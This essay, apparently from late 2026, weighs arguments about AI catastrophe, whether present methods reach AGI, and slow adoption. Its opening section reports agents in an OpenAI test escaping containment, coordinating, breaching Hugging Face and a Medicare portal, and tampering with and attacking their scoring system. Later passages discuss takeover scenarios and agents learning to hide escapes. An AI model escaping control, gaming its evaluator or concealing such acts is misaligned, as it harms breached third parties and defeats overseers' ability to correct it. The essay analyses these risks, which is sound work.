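The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on machines having real intentions while claiming that it doesn't matter whether they do. Asked whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they reply that this is between you and your dictionary. They are right that Stockfish will defend its king whatever the answer. But Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, because nothing outside the board affects how it chooses a move. The third premise requires a system that pursues its goal beyond the task it was given, and the best evidence on whether systems do this comes from the summer of 2026.

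### The agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, although OpenAI had designed the test to keep them apart. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

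Christiano considers this an early loss of control. To get a good score, the agents tampered with records and attacked the system evaluating them, and they ended up controlling it. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. The main differences are that the July agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

Others blame poor security. An OpenAI agent also breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurer. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues that the breach shows the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. On this reading, a company told software to attack computers and failed to contain or monitor it, and better containment and monitoring would have prevented the damage whatever the agents were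 trying to do.

Both readings can be true. The security failures are beyond dispute, but they don't explain why the agents targeted the scoring system. METR, which investigated the incident, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Christiano's account of training predicts roughly this behaviour. The agents also acted outside the task they were given, which Stockfish never does when it plays chess. The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the third premise, because the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to keep people from ever correcting them.

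A future incident could show which reading fits better. Korman's explanation will look sufficient if agents stay inside well-built environments or stop when they find a way out, but not if developers penalise escapes and the agents learn to hide them.

### Whether it could win, and whether people could try again

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world. AI systems like this would have no bodies, but they could operate existing robots and machines, and people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. Christiano says AI could gain the advantage in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

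Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the Narayanan of the normal-technology view), expects AI to start improving itself within a year and still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan argues that AI is a multiplayer game. Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and competing systems and owners would keep any one AI from taking control of the future. This would help if the competitors had different interests, but in July hundreds of copies of the same company's agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. Competition among a few companies whose models share similar flaws might offer less protection than he expects.

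Pinker's point about experiments is the better objection. Even a brilliant strategist has to find out whether a weapon works or how an army will respond, and each trial gives people a chance to notice. The need for experiments would probably slow a takeover, but not by much in fields such as hacking, where an AI can run them inside computers.

The fifth premise follows partly from what a takeover is. Christiano defines it as a situation in which AI systems control Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but they couldn't do that after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

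Sceptics can answer that smaller failures would come first. One happened in July, and OpenAI says it changed how it tests and contains agents as a result. Whether such warnings are enough depends on what people learn from them. In Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano worries that a similar incident with a much stronger model could be hard to recover from, and Mowshowitz suspects that many people's disagreement with him comes down to this point. The risk also accumulates. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one over ten generations would be about 18%.

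Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects the whole argument. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is like an alien invasion, a risk made up mainly in science fiction. But superintelligence, unlike an alien invasion, is something several companies say they are trying to bring about.

### Christiano's odds and their conditions

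News reports of the Toronto lectures mostly quoted one claim, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano did not give a probability for that claim. The probabilities he has given are for different events and periods, and rest on different assumptions.

| When | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported | 4% |
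| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None reported | 15% |
| First lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as quickly as they can, in the easiest way | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November interview | Superintelligence | One year | Development continues on its current course without slowing | About one in three |
| November interview | Loss of control | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
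| November interview | Loss of control | One year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

He doesn't expect developers to take the very fastest route, so the coin flip is not his forecast, and he hopes the probability is much lower. But he says the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also said there was meaningful risk within six to 12 months, though BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gives the period as six to 18 months.

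The November figures are reasonably consistent. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance that it then leads to a takeover give about a 17% chance of takeover, which is significantly more than 10%.

His estimate for the next year has roughly doubled since September, if loss of control means about the same thing in both estimates. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports some of his reasons. He said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than people had made in the previous ten years. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours, the share that AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He had also raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, in large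 part because of METR's report on Anthropic, though he had little confidence in the data behind the change. These are all reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, so they support the first premise much more than the others.

Christiano is an insider, though he was speaking only for himself. He ran safety at the US government's AI agency until 2026 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He also said that any number is someone's subjective opinion, which is close to Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points".

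Other people's estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on television. Alexander's estimate in June was 20%, with no deadline. Marcus sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. An AI takeover need not kill everyone, so Christiano's figures aren't directly comparable with these.

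### Three versions of the argument and their remedies

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme version of this argument. Their claim is only about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, so they don't need the first premise. But to be 95% sure of ruin, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of each of the other four. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out wrong. His criticism applies to their confidence more than to the premises. A reader who accepts it might still put the chance of ruin at 20%, which would be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life.

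Amodei thinks careful people can get through the danger. He calls the risks serious enough to deserve a national security adviser's full attention, but says "our odds are good" if people act decisively. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took a similar position in November. He warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, but said a good outcome was possible if the whole industry changed course (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). This version of the argument allows their companies to keep building, but it requires the second premise to be fixable in the time available.

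The third version of the argument requires the least belief that a catastrophe will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives no probability for loss of control. It says that experts disagree widely and that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are gaining some of them. A government can act on that much without expecting a disaster. Since nobody could be compensated after an extinction, the sensible measures are those that detect or contain problems early, including testing, monitoring, and several layers of safeguards in case one fails.

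People who write about this danger also use different metaphors, which tend to imply a remedy. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, describes humanity walking along the edge of a cliff. That image implies slowing down and moving away from the edge before doing anything else. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from Andrea Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, suggests that most routes end badly and that people need to agree on one of the few that don't. The plan begins with a 20-year ban on superintelligence.

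Amodei compares humanity's development of powerful AI to adolescence, a metaphor he takes from a scene in the film *Contact* where an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived theirs. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes the teenager as having just received the keys to a supercar. The limits Amodei proposes are voluntary measures by companies and simple, narrow laws, which governments could strengthen if the evidence of danger grew. By September he also wanted the industry to slow down. The metaphor assumes that humanity cannot avoid this stage and will probably survive it, and Yudkowsky disputes both assumptions.

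Waiting could also lead to deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that AI could help with deadly viruses, asteroids and runaway climate change, so banning it might remove the tools people need to survive. This is a good reason to consider the harm a long ban could do, but a much weaker objection to a delay of a few years, unless one of those disasters is imminent.

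### Smith on whether an explosion is the right worry

The economist Noah Smith thinks people who discuss AI safety spend too much time on the intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, November 2026), he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen once AI reaches the necessary threshold. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doesn't believe governments could stop AI completely, and he expects alignment researchers to be left behind as soon as an explosion begins.

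He also questions whether an explosion would be any worse than what is already happening. In about three years AI has gone from failing at simple sums to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects that at this steady rate AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

His second argument is the stronger one. None of the five premises is about how quickly AI improves, and a company could lose control of a system even if it was developed no faster than expected. Speed matters because it determines how many smaller failures people can learn from first. If ten years of progress took ten years, many incidents like July's could happen, and people would have time to fix the problems after each one. If the same progress took one year, as Christiano thinks it might, the agents could become far stronger before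 anyone had finished investigating the last escape.

In the first argument, Smith treats the extra years as waiting time, in which people could see their families and try new restaurants. Christiano wants developers to slow down and use the time to secure their models against theft, improve oversight and test alignment methods. Two extra years could be worth a lot or very little, depending on whether anyone knows how to do that work and how well it is going.

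There may also be a way to avoid the worst kind of explosion without stopping progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes using AI to help build better AI, which researchers have done for years, from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. It argues that laws and norms worldwide should forbid the second. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would need a way to tell whether the people in charge still understood what they were approving. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow.

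## The argument that present methods will not reach AGI

The danger argument assumes that companies will build AI much more capable than people. Many critics of language models doubt that companies can do this with anything like present methods, though for different reasons. Some think language models can't reason at all. Others accept that models reason about familiar problems but expect them to fail on unfamiliar ones, or think they lack some component that more training won't supply. Still others think scaling works but yields too little for its cost. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

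### Whether text is enough to learn meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models understand nothing. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a connection between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text has no access to that connection, so it can't learn meaning however much text it trains on. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them. The imitation works until the other castaway meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the slogan for this view.

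Companies now also train models on images and the results of running programs, so the premise about text no longer quite holds. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, because people who have seen bears have written a lot about them. Bender can reply that good advice isn't understanding. She may be right, but then her argument sets no limit on what a model can do, and most definitions of AGI concern only capabilities.

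### Failure outside the training data

Marcus's main complaint is that models go wrong on material unlike their training data. In a lecture that R&D World describes, he said he first wrote about this problem in 1998. In that work he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. The network then put a 0 at the end of odd numbers too. Marcus thinks large models have the same weakness, and that more data hides it by making fewer things unfamiliar. His recent examples include systems that draw five hands when someone asks for three.

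François Chollet, a software engineer who spent years at Google, based a definition of intelligence on a similar complaint. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a high score on a familiar kind of exam shows skill but not necessarily intelligence, because a company can produce that skill by training the system on enough practice problems. Testing for intelligence requires a problem unlike anything in the training data, which is hard to find when the data include much of the internet.

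### World models and learning on the job

LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation. People use one when they decide not to leave a glass on the edge of a table. LeCun doubts that a system can learn one from text, much as Dreyfus thought rules could not capture bodily skill.

LeCun has also argued that errors add up in a system that writes one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 words has a 0.7% chance of staying on course. The arithmetic is right, but a model that can run a program it has written, detect a failure and try again does get back on course.

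Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that an intelligent agent acts towards a goal and learns from what happens next, whereas a language model mostly learns what people would say. He has praised Marcus's criticism of language models. This is mostly consistent with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which warned researchers against building human knowledge into machines, because a model that imitates billions of pages of human writing contains a lot of that knowledge. R&D World calls his praise a reversal because the essay also argued that methods relying on raw computing power beat the alternatives.

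Companies have partly answered Sutton by using reinforcement learning to train language models. But the models largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. During a task a model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is working from, but it loses this when the task ends unless other software saves notes. Bostrom's recruit, who is always on the first day of the job, could learn from such notes where the files are, but probably not a skill that takes months of practice.

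Rodney Brooks makes a narrower argument about robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while companies hope to train humanoid robots largely on videos, which record no touch. Nobody has collected touch data on the scale of text and photographs. The lack of touch data is an obstacle to AGI only if the definition of AGI includes physical work, and collecting the data could remove it.

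### The price of scaling

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Marcus, who expected the trend to run out, cites Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments.

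But a small fall in prediction error can accompany a large rise in ability. Companies have also made gains through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which this law doesn't cover. Marcus was at least partly right that making models bigger would not be enough, but that didn't mean progress would stop, and it has continued.

### What the theorems assume

Some critics claim to have proved that present methods must fail. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. The published rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), restates their problem precisely. A learner receives examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might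 do in it. It must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, such that

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would be human-like in situation s, and ε is a small margin. The algorithm only has to beat random guessing slightly, and the learner only has to find one with some reasonable probability. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could always do this efficiently could also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already considered intractable.

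The proof's weak point is the distribution D. The proof shows at most that no efficient learner succeeds on every possible distribution, including ones designed to be hard. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution, and the rebuttal argues that van Rooij and colleagues were not justified in treating it as an arbitrary one. It also argues that a proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that a given kind of system learns easily. Worst-case results like this often matter little in practice. Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-node neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet companies train networks with billions.

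The low bar is also a problem for the argument that rests on the theorem. If a model has to continue a sentence with one of 50,000 words, 50 of which would be sensible, random guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time, and language models passed that rate long ago. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become larger, but it does suggest that the language people actually use is not one of the hard cases.

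Another group of theorems concerns false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof, which uses Good–Turing estimation, assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true, and that it answers even when it doesn't know. Kalai and three colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model can avoid such errors by saying it doesn't know, and blamed tests that reward lucky guesses but not admissions of ignorance.

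Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, prove more broadly that every model gets some question wrong, by showing how to construct such a question for any given model. They assume that the model has to face every question a computer could in principle answer, which no person could do either. These theorems are good reasons to let a model look facts up, but they don't show that AGI is out of reach.

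### ARC-AGI and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without practice. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 5%, which looked like good evidence for Chollet's view. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has verified that result.

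The foundation released a harder set of grids, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Models that didn't reason at length scored 0%, and the best of those that did scored under 5%. GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. But when the foundation examined how Gemini 3 solved the puzzles, it found that the model matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The puzzles were evidently familiar to the model, so part of the gain was probably what Chollet calls skill.

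ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. An agent has to find out what its moves do, guess the goal and reach it without wasting too many moves. People can solve all the games. In a revision of its launch paper, the foundation reported that the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and on 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

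The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra scored 62.7%. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing its context, which matter in a long game because a model soon accumulates more observations than it can easily use. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), stressed that the difference between the scores was not progress over time. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is more relevant to what a company could get Astra to do, provided that the features help with long tasks in general.

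The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is relevant to the sceptics' argument about memory, because software around the model supplied much of what had been missing. ARC-AGI-3 also tests world modelling on a small scale, since a player has to predict the effect of each move. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen, and the agent has to remember what it learns only until the game ends.

Chollet can still argue that these models needed enormous amounts of training to do what people can do right away. He has written that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to devise. Models took five years to do well on the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark, less than one year on the second, and about six months on the third.

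### The proofs of 2026 and who has checked them

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of novelty than puzzles, because nobody could have put the answers in the training data. In 2026 AI helped produce claimed solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem is whether, under the standard equations for fluids, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to show that it can, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step (International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*). The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force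 sets it moving. The official problem allows such a force (The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*), but many mathematicians care more about the case without one.

Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code doesn't match the 166-page paper. He thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). The computer check therefore supports the code, but experts still have to judge the paper by reading it.

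Two newer claims are much less secure. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a paper, written with AI help, that claims the same breakdown without any outside force. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released the numerical calculation the proof depends on. OpenAI also says it has proved part of a third Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is keeping the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists considers them.

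The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. This would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It is written as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper.

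A Lean proof can mislead if the code states an easier theorem than the intended one, adds assumptions, or exploits a bug in the checker. Volunteers looked for all three problems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem is identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement that several independent checkers accepted the proof, and that two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

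A physics student's claim to have debunked the proof spread widely online, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that the proof has held up with the experts. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but that isn't a sign of doubt, because its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

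Hardly anyone can read the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave its length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke and said it was about 60,000. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a reasonable complaint about the proof's value to mathematics, but it doesn't support the claim that models only repeat what they have read, because the proof was not in the training data.

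Marcus (2026) raises a better objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge gives Claude more credit, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). OpenAI's agents apparently needed less guidance on Navier–Stokes, though people had already been close to a solution.

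Marcus also points out that the work relied on Lean and Mathlib, and that medicine and business have nothing like them. He compares the work to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which didn't generalise to much else. The comparison fits Lean better than Claude, since Deep Blue only played chess and Claude also writes software and business letters. Lean is a symbolic program, so Marcus can fairly count the proof as a success for the hybrid systems he prefers. But if a hybrid is only a language model with a good checking tool, companies are already building them, and the need for one is no reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

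### The claims that remain

| Claim | State in December 2026 | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't reason | Refuted, as a claim about what they can do | Serious errors in the checked proofs |
| Learning human-like behaviour is intractable | Refuted as an argument against AGI | A proof about the behaviour people actually show |
| Models fail on problems unlike their training | Weakened | A new test, easy for people, that defeats models for years |
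| Scaling yields too little for its cost | Weakened | A long stall despite rising spending |
| Models can't keep learning on the job | Standing | A model that gets steadily better at one job over months of doing it |
| Models lack a good model of the physical world | Standing | Robots that do housework in unfamiliar homes |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lacked continual learning. He also said coding agents had been little help with his latest project, and he called much of their output slop. On 26 December, after better models had come out, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. He had changed his mind about how useful agents were, but he did not withdraw his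 estimate for AGI. The two views are compatible because an agent can transform programming without retaining what it learns from one day to the next.

LeCun has hardly changed his view. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and in September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. The proofs and the small games of ARC-AGI-3 are weak tests of his claim about the physical world.

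Marcus still thinks current AI is too unreliable for many uses, and The Week quotes him as ruling out a singularity this decade. But his case now depends more on whether answers can be checked. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verifiable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and the models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks in November fit that prediction. The prediction would look doubtful if models became as good at work that no program can score as they are at work that can be scored.

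## The argument that AI will change the world slowly

AI could change the world slowly even if every criticism of present methods is wrong. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that a new ability affects the world only after companies build it into products and people reorganise their work around those products. With electricity, computers and the internet, that took decades.

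In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI may be as transformative as electricity, but over "decades, not months or years". Many readers took "normal technology" to mean unimportant technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noted that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because they don't expect models to stop improving, and they said a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt them either. Their argument can therefore be tested by evidence about what people do with AI, but not by most news about AI models.

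### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; adoption, in which a person or firm decides to use a product; and diffusion, in which use spreads through society. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank trace the process in programming, from language models to AI code editors to individuals making simple apps for themselves.

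Invention is slower than it looks because researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation slows down where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI company may have to learn it separately in each one.

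Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

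Their argument about diffusion relies on the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed people.

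The comparison may exaggerate the delay, since a firm can change its software without altering its buildings. But some delays have little to do with construction. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are well known.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI speeds up the steps that account for 80 of them tenfold. Those steps now take 8 days and the rest still take 20, so the process takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its steps instantly, the process would take 20 days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

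speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI ten times faster | AI a hundred times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

When AI handles 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster achieves little compared with extending it to more of the work, and the last few per cent matter most. If AI does its share a hundred times faster, raising that share from 95% to 100% makes the whole process six times as fast. The normal-technology view could therefore look right for years and then fail quite suddenly in any field where AI learned to do the remaining steps.

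The limit also no longer applies if people remove the slow steps, as factory owners eventually did. That may be hard, because many of them involve waiting for a court date, a planning decision or the end of a drug trial, not doing a task. A cleverer model can't make patients show side effects sooner, though it might choose better drugs to test.

### Users, firms and hours

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse having access to AI with using it. In August 2024, according to a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day.

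Newer figures come from the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The bureau then widened the question to include any business function, which immediately raised the figure, so the two series are not directly comparable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share on the wider question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031.

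User numbers and revenue have grown much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these users were curious early adopters, because ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But growth picked up again, and Altman reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold that year.

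Revenue can't have grown that fast just because a few more firms signed up. Existing customers must also be using AI much more, or paying much more for it. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they say that hours of use matter more than the number of users. The Census figures count a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Both sides can therefore be right about part of the data, since the number of firms using AI can grow slowly while use or spending grows fast within some of them.

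### More code than software

Programmers took up AI early and can usually check its work, so software should show large gains sooner than most fields. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

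The trial was small, and the developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI could help them less. The trial is more useful as evidence about self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. That is a reason to be careful with company surveys in which staff say AI has multiplied their output.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. These would often have been the tasks on which AI helped most.

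Faster programmers don't necessarily produce more useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law can reproduce the gap between coding and releases. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise releases by 30%. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest effect they found, and programmers may have written code that nobody needed.

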